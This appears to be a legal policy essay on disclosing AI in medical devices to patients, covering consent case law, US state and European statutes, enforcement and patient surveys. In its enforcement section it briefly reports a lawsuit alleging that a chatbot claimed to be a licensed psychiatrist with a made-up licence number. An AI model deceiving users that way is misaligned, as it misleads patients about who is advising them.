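Cohen's article is mainly about AI that helps a doctor choose a treatment. Some of the closest cases to AI inside a device involve ordinary equipment. In *Sinclair v. Block* (1993), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that an obstetrician did not need separate consent to use forceps during a delivery. Cohen cites a description of forceps as simply a tool for carrying out treatment the patient has already agreed to. A surgeon could make the same argument about a navigation system, and a radiographer could make it even more plausibly about noise-reduction software.

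Courts have sometimes required more disclosure when equipment was new to the people using it. In *DeGennaro v. Tandon* (2005), a Connecticut court held that a dentist should have told her patient that she was using unfamiliar equipment in an office that was not ready for business. Relias Media, a healthcare publisher, reports a case in which a neurosurgeon used a laser that nobody had used for that kind of surgery before. He did not tell the patient this, or that he had never done the procedure himself. The tip of the probe broke off, carbon dioxide blasted into the patient's brain, and the patient fell into a coma. The jury found that the surgeon had not obtained proper informed consent.

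*Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012) extended the duty to a hospital. A badly injured child on a ventilator needed a CT scan on another floor. The hospital owned no portable ventilator, so it let staff use one that was there for a sales demonstration. The machine failed on the way, and the child died shortly afterwards. Utah's Court of Appeals held that a hospital should have its own duty to obtain informed consent when it authorises the use of unfamiliar equipment under its control, though the treating doctor may carry out that duty. Cohen notes that other courts have not built much on the decision.

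All three cases depended at least partly on unfamiliarity. By that reasoning, a patient has the strongest claim to be told about AI in a hospital's first weeks with a new navigation system, and a much weaker one after several hundred operations. Koliou and colleagues report a similar view in legal analyses from the US, the UK and Germany, which suggest that existing ideas such as material risk and experimental use can deal with AI, and that patients may need fuller disclosure while its use is experimental or transitional.

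Courts have mostly rejected patients' arguments that a doctor should have told them about a device's regulatory status. The leading case is *Southard v. Temple University Hospital* (Cappy, 2001). In 1992, surgeons in Philadelphia fixed part of Branes Southard's spine with metal screws, which were removed less than two years later. The surgeons had not told him that the FDA put screws used in that part of the spine in Class III, its most strictly regulated category, because it did not have enough information to be reasonably sure they were safe and effective.

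A lower appeals court thought a jury might find the classification material, since a patient who knew about it might have chosen a more conventional treatment. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court disagreed. It held that FDA labels "do not speak directly to the medical issues surrounding a particular surgery". Doctors may legally use a device for a purpose the FDA has not cleared, and many surgeons considered these screws standard care. The court said clinical trials were different because doctors in them agree to special consent rules. Courts in Florida and Ohio had already reached the same result, and a New Jersey appeals court followed, according to The Gray Sheet's *Pedicle Screw FDA Status Irrelevant To Informed Consent, N.J. Court Finds* (2002). But in *Corrigan v. Methodist Hospital* (1994), a federal judge in Pennsylvania had treated the screws' investigational status as something a jury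 could find material.

*Southard* suggests that a surgeon need not tell a patient that the FDA cleared an AI-enabled device by comparing it with an older product that had no AI. It also makes it hard to argue that doctors must disclose merely that a device contains AI, since a patient can't judge his risk of injury from that fact any more than he can from an FDA class. But the court was discussing a regulator's label, not evidence about how well the screws worked. If a hospital knew that its navigation software often drew paths too close to the skull, the surgeon couldn't use *Southard* to justify withholding that information.

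The decision is also hard to reconcile with one of Cohen's exceptions. He thinks a doctor may have to mention AI when there is no regulatory review or other good reason to trust it. Yet Southard's surgeons did not have to tell him that the FDA lacked enough evidence about the screws. A Pennsylvania patient might do better under the state's consent statute, which covers experimental devices but came too late for Southard.

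### Rodriguez's proposed rule

In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a Note in the *Michigan Law Review*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that when AI materially shapes a medical judgement, its role is a material fact under *Canterbury*. Consent law assumes that a person made the diagnosis and could, in principle, explain it. A patient who doesn't know that software helped to make the diagnosis is therefore mistaken about whose judgement she is relying on.

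Like Cohen, Rodriguez relies on cases about substitute surgeons, but also cites disputes over trainees who take part in care and hospitals that send scans elsewhere to be read. The two disagree mainly about whether AI is more like a journal article or another doctor. Cohen thinks the comparison with another doctor is strong when staff adopt the AI's recommendation automatically and weak when it is one consideration among many. Rodriguez's argument implies that this understates AI's role in radiology. AI prioritizes scans, marks suspicious areas and provides a first impression that the radiologist may find hard to put aside, so it can become a co-author of the diagnosis even though she signs the report.

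Rodriguez therefore proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, which would require clinicians to tell patients about AI once it is no longer a background tool but a "meaningful participant" in a judgement about diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians would not have to explain how the model works, let the patient veto it or offer care without AI. Notifying patients in this way would burden hospitals much less than asking permission.

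Noise-reduction software would probably remain a background tool under this rule. IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image, would clearly be a meaningful participant. The sinus software might be one too, if the surgeon normally follows its path. Triage software is harder to place. Rodriguez counts it among the systems that guide a radiologist's attention, but if it only changes the order of the queue, it may not have affected her conclusion about a particular scan. The radiologist would also have to judge how much the software had influenced her, which people are not very good at.

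Timing is a bigger problem for the proposal. Informed consent concerns a decision about a treatment or test, and by the time software analyses a scan, the patient has already agreed to it. If the software finds something, the patient can consider the AI's part when deciding on a biopsy. If it finds nothing, there may be no decision left to make. In Rodriguez's opening example, a doctor tells a patient that an MRI scan shows no tumour, and weeks later the patient learns that an algorithm ruled out cancer. The patient may reasonably feel misled, but it isn't obvious which treatment she consented to without enough information. A hospital could avoid this problem by mentioning AI before the scan, but it would then have to describe software that might play no meaningful part.

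Rodriguez accepts that current law would not have required anyone to tell this patient about the algorithm, and so largely agrees with Cohen about existing law. The Note is a proposal for how courts and hospitals should apply *Canterbury*. Even if courts accepted it, a patient seeking damages would still have to prove causation.

### Who has to tell the patient

A duty to mention AI would do little good if it fell on someone who knew nothing about the equipment. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered who must give patients the information they need. Surgeon Steven Toms had perforated Megan Shinal's carotid artery during brain tumour surgery, leaving her with brain damage and partial blindness. Before the operation, she had put some of her questions to his assistant. The trial judge told jurors they could count information from any qualified person assisting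 the surgeon, and they found for Toms, according to *Delegation of Physician Responsibility in Obtaining Informed Consent*.

The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial by four votes to three. It held that a doctor may not leave this task to others, because consent requires a "back-and-forth, face-to-face exchange" (majority opinion, quoted by the law firm Newman Williams, 2017). Justice Max Baer dissented, warning of a "far-reaching, negative impact" on medical practice (Robeznieks, *Informed-consent ruling may have “far-reaching, negative impact”*, AMA).

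Doctors' groups lobbied against the ruling, and in June 2021 the state changed the law. The Pennsylvania Medical Society (2021) welcomed the new statute, which took effect immediately. A doctor can now leave the consent conversation to another qualified practitioner, including a resident, a physician assistant, a nurse practitioner or, in some cases, a registered nurse. The patient can still insist on having it with the doctor. The statute requires the practitioner to know about the patient's condition and the procedure, but not about the equipment.

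Delegating the consent conversation could help or hinder the disclosure of AI. A nurse who prepares patients for sinus surgery every week could learn one sentence about the navigation software and say it reliably. But the more people there are between the operating room and the consent conversation, the less likely the nurse is to hear about a software update.

The hospital may have no consent duty, even though it bought the software and received its manual. According to the law firm Post & Schell, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in an earlier case, *Valles*, that a hospital is not automatically liable when a doctor fails to obtain informed consent, because it doesn't control how the doctor does so. This rule makes more sense for a conversation about whether to operate, where the doctor has the relevant knowledge, than for embedded AI. The Utah court's approach in *Nguyen*, which puts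 some of the responsibility on the hospital, seems better suited to embedded AI.

### Recent rulings and mock jurors

No US court appears to have published a ruling on whether a doctor's silence about AI invalidated a patient's consent. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (October 2025) that there was little case law and that current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. Like Cohen, she made an exception for patients who ask directly, and she added one for AI whose role is material to a decision about surgery or treatment. The second exception leaves open what counts as material.

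Recent cases about undisclosed AI in healthcare have mostly concerned recording. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed wiretap claims over a dental company's AI-enabled phone service, which allegedly recorded and analysed patients' calls without permission, but let the plaintiffs refile. The blog post *AI Is Listening in Your Doctor's Office* (2026) describes the ruling as an early reference point for AI transcription. The ruling doesn't help with the sinus case, because wiretap law covers who may listen to a conversation, not what a surgeon must explain.

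Lawyers expect consent claims about AI. For *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), eight lawyers wrote memos on invented disputes over medical AI. In one dispute, a doctor used an AI translation tool that leaked a patient's private information. The analysis included a possible claim that the doctor had failed to disclose the tool's risks and obtain consent. It also suggested that patients may be more likely to sue over a tool the doctor chose than over one the hospital required. If so, a surgeon who picks her own AI navigation system has more reason to mention it than a radiologist who uses what the hospital installed.

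Some experimental evidence shows how jurors might react to AI, though it mostly concerns mistakes. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to side with the patient if AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. A patient's lawyer would therefore want to know what the software found, even in a case unrelated to consent.

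Research on deception is more relevant to non-disclosure. In *Commonsense Consent* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2020), the psychologist and lawyer Roseanna Sommers found that many lay people think a deceived person can still validly consent, unless the lie concerns the essential nature of what they are agreeing to. The study was not about AI, but jurors who think this way would probably accept that the man in the sinus example had consented to his operation, even if they thought the surgeon should have told him about the software.

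## Laws that require patients to be told about AI

Court-made consent law rarely requires doctors to mention AI, so any general duty to do so has to come from a legislature. Italy, France and, on one reading, Texas have passed laws broad enough to cover a trained model inside a scanner. Most other laws apply only when AI communicates with patients or records them, which the AI in medical equipment seldom does. Nearly all the laws require that patients be told about AI but don't give them a choice about its use.

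### Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content, predictions or recommendations. A neural network that turns an MRI scanner's signals into a picture fits that definition.

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* requires health care providers to tell patients, or their representatives, if an AI system is "used in relation to health care service or treatment". Providers must do so no later than the day the service or treatment begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, and it may be a link to a web page.

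The required notice is hard to apply to AI built into medical equipment. The healthcare clause takes its wording from a clause that requires government agencies to tell a consumer that she "is interacting with" an AI system, but a patient in a CT scanner isn't interacting with its noise-reduction software in any ordinary sense.

Accounts of the Texas disclosure duty differ on which AI it covers. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* warns that the law could affect virtually any AI system used in connection with care. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* applies the duty to care in which the patient interacts with AI, which would leave out most equipment.

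The broad reading seems better. If legislators had meant only chatbots and similar tools, they would have had no reason to write "used in relation to", and courts must interpret the Act broadly to promote purposes that include transparency about AI's risks. But this reading requires hospitals to give some patients a notice that is literally untrue. No court appears to have settled the question. A cautious hospital would probably follow the broad reading anyway, since adding a sentence to a form takes little effort.

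Patients cannot sue under HB 149. The state attorney general enforces it, and must first give the provider 60 days to fix the violation. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it doesn't, plus a daily penalty if the violation continues. It is unclear whether a missed notice is curable, because a hospital can tell the patient late but can no longer tell her before the scan. Once a court has found a violation, and if the attorney general recommends it, the agency that licensed the provider can also suspend or revoke the licence and impose a penalty of up to $100,000. But Texas law presumes that the provider used reasonable care, which would help a clinic that didn't know its scanner contained AI.

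The second Texas law, *S.B. No. 1188*, has applied since September 2025 and mostly concerns electronic health records. It requires practitioners who use AI "for diagnostic purposes" to disclose this to patients. Those purposes include getting a recommendation on diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's medical record. Cohen's example of the man with prostate cancer, whose physician consulted a machine-learning system without mentioning it, closely fits this description, so in Texas the physician would now have to tell him.

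SB 1188 doesn't say when or how the practitioner must make the disclosure, and it has no exception for emergencies. Civil penalties are up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one, and $250,000 if someone knowingly used health information for financial gain. A practitioner who breaks the law three or more times can lose her licence.

It is less clear how SB 1188 applies to devices. Software that checks a scan for a perforated bowel has a diagnostic purpose, even though it analyses an image rather than the written record. Noise reduction helps a radiologist make a diagnosis without suggesting one, so it probably falls outside the law. Surgical navigation guides treatment that the surgeon has already chosen, and probably does too.

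### California and other US states

California's AB 3030 has been in force since January 2025. According to AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), it applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a written or spoken communication about a patient's clinical information. The communication must include instructions for reaching a human and a disclaimer that generative AI produced it.

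The disclaimer goes at the top of a letter or email, stays on screen throughout a chat or video, and comes at both the start and the end of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as is any communication that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. The state's licensing authorities handle violations by hospitals and clinics, and its medical boards handle those by physicians.

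AB 3030 misses most AI in equipment because it covers only generative AI and only messages to patients. According to a post on LexBlog, generative AI is software that creates something new, as opposed to software that makes a prediction or recommendation about existing data, so a program that flags scans isn't covered. A scanner's reconstruction model might count as generative because it produces an image, but the image goes to a radiologist and is not a message to the patient. If the hospital later posted the scan to the patient's online account, the radiologist's review would probably exempt it.

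California has no broader duty to tell patients about AI. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), published in August, confirms that the state's Medical Practice Act does not require physicians to notify patients that they use AI. The analysis concerns AB 1979, a bill to protect clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. The bill would require hospitals to change how they use AI without requiring them to tell patients more about it.

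In May 2026, Colorado legislators replaced the state's broad 2024 AI act with a narrower law before the act took effect, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), a law firm's survey of new legislation. The 2024 act would have required individual notices to people affected by certain automated decisions. Under the new law, a prominent notice on a public website will generally be enough. The new law also exempts FDA-regulated medical devices and most activities of hospitals covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. A Colorado hospital therefore has two separate grounds for not telling patients about an AI-enabled scanner.

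Utah's rule also covers conversations. It requires doctors and other licensed professionals to disclose generative AI when a client interacts with it in a high-risk exchange, such as one that gives medical advice.

Other states have mostly legislated on different matters. Manatt Health counts more than 280 health-related AI bills in the first half of 2026, of which 29 became law. Eight of these laws concern chatbots, seven concern clinical care, mainly therapy, and several others regulate insurers. Minnesota now requires insurers to tell members when they use AI to review requests for treatment. A patient there could learn that her insurer used AI to review a request for an MRI scan without learning that the scanner used AI to produce the image.

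### Italy and France

Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025 (Italian Parliament, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) has by far the simplest trigger for disclosure. In force since October 2025, it gives the person concerned the right to be informed about the use of AI technologies. This right applies even if the patient doesn't interact with the AI and the AI doesn't make a decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* interprets the law as requiring disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, which would include all the devices discussed here.

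Article 7 doesn't specify who must inform the patient, when or in what form, and it has no exceptions or penalty. Article 8 allows certain researchers who reuse health data to inform people through a general notice on a website, but Article 7 doesn't address whether a hospital may use such a notice to inform patients about AI in their care. Article 13 requires professionals in general to tell clients, in clear, simple and full language, about the AI systems they use.

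Hospitals could also rely on the law's weakest point, its relationship to the EU's AI Act. Under Article 3, the law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act, so a hospital might argue that Article 7 can't require it to tell patients about a scanner if the AI Act doesn't. That argument would leave very little of the right to be informed, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid it.

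The newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hi-Tech Healthcare*, by contrast, says Articles 7 and 13 require the patient's specific informed consent to AI, in written or digital form. The text of Article 7 gives patients only a right to be informed. A hospital that asks for consent has to accommodate patients who refuse. According to pharmaphorum's *What US healthcare companies and medical researchers need to know*, the government had until October 2026 to issue decrees and guidance under the law.

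France's 2021 bioethics law requires health professionals to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, treatment or care, and to give them the interpretation of its result (Fasan, 2025, *L’intelligenza artificiale nella relazione di cura*). The professionals must themselves be told that AI is in use, and developers must make sure that users can understand how it works.

The French provision, Article L. 4001-3 of the Public Health Code, is unusual because it refers to medical devices whose algorithms learned from large amounts of data. It was written with AI-enabled medical devices in mind, not chatbots. It also reflects the fact that clinicians can't tell patients what nobody has told them. But the duty to inform the patient falls on the professional who decides to use the device. A radiographer working with a noise-reduction setting that the hospital fixed two years ago might reasonably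 say that she didn't make that decision. The article itself sets no penalty.

### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act cover what people affected by AI must be told. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires manufacturers to design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction starts. This does not apply if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

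Some medical devices do interact with patients. Manatt Health describes an American product from UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2026. It communicates with patients between appointments and adjusts their medication doses within limits a clinician sets. Article 50 would apply if UpDoc sold it in Europe. Article 50 doesn't apply to an MRI scanner or a surgical navigation system, because neither interacts with the patient in this way.

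Article 26(11) looks more promising because it doesn't depend on whether people interact with the AI. A deployer, such as a hospital, must inform people when it uses a high-risk AI system to make or help make decisions about them. Most AI-enabled medical devices are high-risk, so this rule would seem to require that patients be told about them.

The EU AI Act mostly won't require patients to be told about AI in medical devices, because its duty to inform people covers only some high-risk systems. A medical device usually counts as high-risk under Article 6(1), which covers products that need an independent body's assessment under existing product law. Other systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as choosing job applicants or scoring people's credit. The duty to inform, in Article 26(11), applies only to Annex III systems, so it will give job applicants a right to know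 that an employer used AI to sift applications. A patient will have no equivalent right to know that AI guided her surgeon.

Article 86 has the same limit, because it covers only decisions based on the output of a system listed in Annex III. People significantly affected by such a decision have a right to an explanation of the AI's role if they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

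Emergency flagging software might be an exception, since Annex III includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The phrase most naturally describes software that decides which patient in an emergency department a doctor sees first. A program that moves a scan up a radiologist's queue ranks images, and many of the patients are not in an emergency department. The program would come closer to fitting the Annex III category if a hospital used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The manufacturer's stated purpose for the product would also matter a great deal.

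The EU has also changed when the high-risk rules start. Under an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, they apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI-enabled medical devices, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. Device manufacturers must therefore give hospitals the instructions required by Article 13 from August 2028, unless the EU also adopts the Commission's separate proposal to move medical devices into another part of the Act. The later date for devices makes little difference to patients, since neither Article 26(11) nor Article 86 covers a device that is high-risk only through product law.

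### What data-protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires European hospitals to tell patients what they do with personal data, why, and who receives it. A hospital that sends scans to a software company's server should therefore mention the company, or at least the kind of company, in its privacy notice. The notice doesn't generally have to say that the software contains a trained model.

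The GDPR requires organisations to give patients meaningful information about the logic behind decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 also restricts such decisions. The gynaecology review points out that a clinician's meaningful involvement may take decision-support software outside these rules. A radiologist who reads every scan herself would normally count as meaningfully involved.

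In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice weakened the defence that a human was involved in a decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. A patient could try the same argument about software whose recommendations doctors almost always follow.

The implanted heart monitor may be the best candidate among the four devices, because no clinician reviews the alerts that Medtronic's algorithms filter out. The patient would still have to show that removing an alert was a decision that significantly affected her. That would be fairly easy if a real abnormal rhythm went unnoticed and she collapsed, and much harder if nothing happened.

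HIPAA requires less in the United States. It lets hospitals use patients' information for treatment without asking them, and it doesn't require hospitals' privacy notices to mention AI.

### Four devices and eleven sets of rules

The table shows how these laws apply to a deep-learning MRI scanner, software that flags urgent scans, a surgical navigation system and an implanted heart monitor whose alerts pass through an AI filter. "Yes" means that someone must tell the patient about the AI. Many of the answers are interpretations, since courts have barely considered these laws.

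| Law | MRI scanner | Flagging software | Surgical navigation | Heart monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | Yes on the broad reading | Yes on the broad reading | Yes on the broad reading | Yes on the broad reading |
| Texas SB 1188 | Probably not | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| California AB 3030 | No | No | No | No |
| Colorado's 2026 law | No, exempt | No, exempt | No, exempt | No, exempt |
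| Utah's rule on generative AI | No | No | No | No |
| State laws on AI recording and therapy | No | No | No | No |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France, Article L. 4001-3 | Probably, if a professional chose to use it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 50 | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | No | Possibly, from December 2027 | No | No |
| GDPR rules on automated decisions | No | Probably not | No | Arguable |

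Whether these laws cover a product has little to do with its risk. Of the four products, only the navigation system guides instruments inside the body, yet outside Italy and France, only the broad reading of HB 149 would require that patients be told about its AI. The laws cover the flagging software better, although a radiologist reads the scan whatever the software finds. Legislators seem to recognise AI more easily when it gives a diagnostic opinion than when it draws a line on a surgeon's screen.

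Most of these laws are meant to keep people from mistaking a computer for a person, which helps explain the gaps. Someone chatting with a computer might think she is chatting with a nurse, and a disclaimer corrects the mistake. A patient having a scan is more likely to be wrong about how the equipment works, or about how much of a conclusion came from software, and a rule about interaction doesn't correct that.

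The exemptions also make more sense for messages than for medical devices. California's exemption for a letter that a doctor has checked is sensible, because she can compare the letter with what she knows about the patient and correct it. A radiologist can't check a reconstructed image in the same way, because she never sees the image that the scanner would have produced without AI. Colorado's exemption for FDA-regulated devices avoids duplicating the agency's safety review, but the FDA doesn't require hospitals to tell patients about AI either.

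The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities* calls AB 3030's scope narrow and based on use. One advantage of a narrow law is that a clinic can easily tell whether it sends patients messages written by AI. By contrast, a hospital complying with Italy's Article 7 first has to find every AI model in its equipment, and few hospitals have the inventory they would need.

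### Why patients hear about note-taking software

Patients are much more likely to be asked to consent to an AI scribe, software that drafts a doctor's notes, than to AI in a scanner, even though a scribe is usually not a medical device.

Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, review the possible legal reasons for telling patients about software that records and transcribes their visits. US consent doctrine probably doesn't require doctors to disclose the software, since it plays no part in choosing a treatment. Software that only transcribes, without interpreting patients' records, is unlikely to count as a device under federal law. AB 3030 doesn't apply to a draft that a physician has reviewed. But wiretapping laws may require the patient's consent to the recording.

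Breaking those laws can lead to a criminal conviction. Gerke and Simon describe *US v. Hollern*, in which a chiropractor had patients sign forms allowing him to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in persuading patients to accept long courses of treatment. A court convicted him under the Federal Wiretap Act because the patients hadn't properly consented to that use. A hospital's lawyers will pay more attention to a law with criminal penalties than to a vague duty to explain equipment.

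Manatt Health reports that Louisiana and Rhode Island now require providers to notify patients when AI records or documents a visit. Maine and Colorado require consent before a therapist uses AI to record or transcribe a session. Maine therapists must also explain how the software's operator will store the data, whether it will use them for training, and when it will delete them. Rhode Island's consent rule for therapy covers only AI companions and tools that simulate emotional attachment.

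Arizona will go further by requiring behavioural-health professionals, from January 2027, to obtain and document informed consent before providing services that involve AI or machine learning (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). The requirement will apply even if nothing is recorded and the patient never converses with a machine. If the same rule applied to radiologists and surgeons, it would cover all four devices in the table.

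A patient can therefore have a say over the software that types up a consultation without being told about the software that guides the operation. That is odd if the aim is to protect patients from physical harm, though a mistake in the notes can also hurt someone. It is less odd if the aim is to protect privacy, because people understand what being recorded means. It is also easier to accommodate a patient who refuses the note-taking software, because the doctor can type the notes instead.

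Even so, asking patients for consent doesn't guarantee them a free choice. Gerke and Simon discuss a hypothetical patient who declines the recording because she wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms. After a medical assistant tells her that most patients consent and the doctor explains that the software now does the documentation, she gives in and never asks her question.

### Enforcement and general notices

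No regulator appears to have penalized a hospital or doctor publicly for failing to tell a patient about AI in a medical device. The broadest laws are new, and Italy's Article 7 has no penalty of its own. In Texas, the attorney general can demand information about an AI system under HB 149 only after someone submits a complaint online, and a patient who doesn't know that a scanner uses AI has no reason to complain.

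Regulators have taken some action over healthcare AI, but for alleged false statements rather than for failing to tell patients that AI was used. In 2024, before either disclosure law, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records. The state alleged that the company had exaggerated the software's accuracy. In May 2026, according to Manatt Health, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI because one of its chatbots had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a made-up licence number. A failure to tell patients that a scanner uses AI is harder to notice than a false statement that somebody can quote.

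A hospital can probably comply with HB 149 through a general notice. The statute requires disclosure that AI is in use, but not the product's name or a description of what it does. TMLT, which insures Texas physicians against malpractice claims, offers sample statements in *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*. A hospital could add a sentence, with a link to a web page, to the paperwork that patients sign on arrival.

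An early version of the Texas bill expressly allowed disclosure through "entry waiver forms". The enacted law omits that clause but doesn't seem to rule out such a form. A waiting-room poster would be riskier, because the provider must give the disclosure to the patient, and a patient may not see a poster. The disclosure is due by the day the service first takes place, so a hospital might argue that one notice covers years of treatment, including AI added later in a software update.

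General notices cost little and don't require staff at the desk to know which scanner has which software, but patients learn very little from them. "We may use AI in your care" is equally true of a hospital with one note-taking program and a hospital where AI guides instruments near the brain. A patient who wanted to avoid AI guidance in surgery, or to discuss it with the surgeon, would learn from the notice only that it might be worth asking whether the hospital uses it.

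### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried to restrain state AI laws, so far with little direct effect on disclosure to patients. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that it considered too burdensome. The order also required the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of such laws by 11 March 2026, but Manatt Health reported in its summer survey that the evaluation still hadn't appeared.

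The Justice Department first acted under the order in April 2026, when it supported a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's original act. The department argued that the act's rules on algorithmic discrimination violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A federal court paused enforcement within days, and Colorado passed its narrower replacement the next month. The requirement for individual notices was dropped along with the rest of the original act, although the challenge wasn't about telling patients anything. State politicians had already wanted to revise the act, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason they replaced it.

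An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can. In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would block state laws on the development of AI models, but it would expressly leave in place state laws on how people use AI. The duties in Texas and California fall on doctors and hospitals that use AI, so the draft would leave them in place. It would be more likely to block a state law that required manufacturers to build models in a particular way, for instance so that a scanner displayed a notice to the patient.

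## What patients know, want and do when told

### What people know

Most Americans either don't know whether AI has been used in their care or believe that it hasn't. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, a nationally representative sample. 16% said that, to the best of their knowledge, a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, 37% said no provider had, and 46% weren't sure.

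Some of the 37% are probably wrong. Anyone who has had an MRI scan in recent years may have had a neural network form part of the image, with no sign of it during the visit. The 16% may be thinking mainly of AI that patients can notice, such as note-taking software. Most physicians in the AMA's survey counted as AI users, but a doctor who uses AI for some tasks doesn't use it on every patient.

People with more education were more likely to say that a provider had used AI in their care. The share was 25% among people with a postgraduate degree and 11% among those with a high school education or less. But at every level of education, between 44% and 48% weren't sure. Only 22% of the people who said a provider had used AI felt they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it.

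### Which uses people want to hear about

Far more people want to be told than think they know. In the same survey, 72% called it very or extremely important that a provider tell them about AI in their care, and 7% thought it of little or no importance. The answers depended on the task. This table gives the percentage who said a provider should tell them about each use:

| Use of AI | All adults | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian (English speakers) |
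|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81 | 85 | 78 | 65 | 84 |
| Making a diagnosis | 81 | 86 | 72 | 64 | 83 |
| Explaining lab results | 80 | 84 | 75 | 65 | 77 |
| Taking notes at an appointment | 72 | 75 | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64 | 65 | 64 | 58 | 63 |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56 | 57 | 60 | 46 | 53 |

Software that flags a blood clot on a CT scan clearly belongs in the first row. Noise reduction inside the scanner is harder to place because it helps make the image rather than analyse it. The list has no row for software that guides a surgeon's instruments or filters alerts from an implant.

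Many people want a say in whether a provider uses AI in their care, as well as information about it. About half (53%) felt they had little or no say, and 63% wanted more, three times as many as were comfortable with what they had. However, "say" could mean the right to refuse a particular program or just the chance to ask about it.

An earlier survey, reported in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt, Nong and colleagues, 2024), produced similar results. In June and July 2023, 2,021 US adults rated how true it was that being notified about AI in their own care was important to them. Of these, 62.7% answered "very true", and only 4.8% did not find notification important. On the same four-point scale, people in a previous study had cared somewhat less about being notified of the use of their health information or tissue samples (averages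 of 3.15 and 3.13, against 3.39 for AI).

The 4.8% probably understates how many people are indifferent. The other three possible answers were "somewhat", "fairly" and "very" true, so anyone with even a mild preference for being told had to agree. Malcom explains in *People want to know if AI is used in their health care* that respondents also watched a video before answering, about possible uses of AI such as reading X-rays and suggesting treatments. The video gave people some idea of what the question was about, but it may also have made AI seem more important to them.

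Both surveys found that women and older people wanted notification somewhat more than men and younger people did, and that white respondents wanted it more than Black respondents. In the 2026 survey, the racial gap was widest for diagnosis, at 22 percentage points. Black respondents were also more likely than white respondents to say they weren't sure. Platt and colleagues suggest that notification may be necessary but not sufficient, given the history of unequal treatment in medicine. People who expect little from hospitals may also see little value in being notified, but neither survey tested this.

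### The doctor's own tool

In long interviews, a fair number of patients don't mind whether anyone tells them that AI is being used. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues interviewed 16 men with prostate cancer at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium. They asked the men to imagine a program that helps doctors interpret MRI scans and avoid unnecessary biopsies. "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," one man said of his physician, adding that he doesn't ask a plumber which tools he uses either.

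Others in the study disagreed. One patient wanted to know so that he could tell when AI had influenced the physician's opinion. Another wanted patients to be able to base their decision about an operation on whether AI was involved. The researchers link these differences to how much each man trusted his physician and how much control he wanted. The 11 physicians they interviewed were also divided. Some thought telling patients was part of respecting their autonomy, while a radiologist feared it would "add confusion to the clarity of our report".

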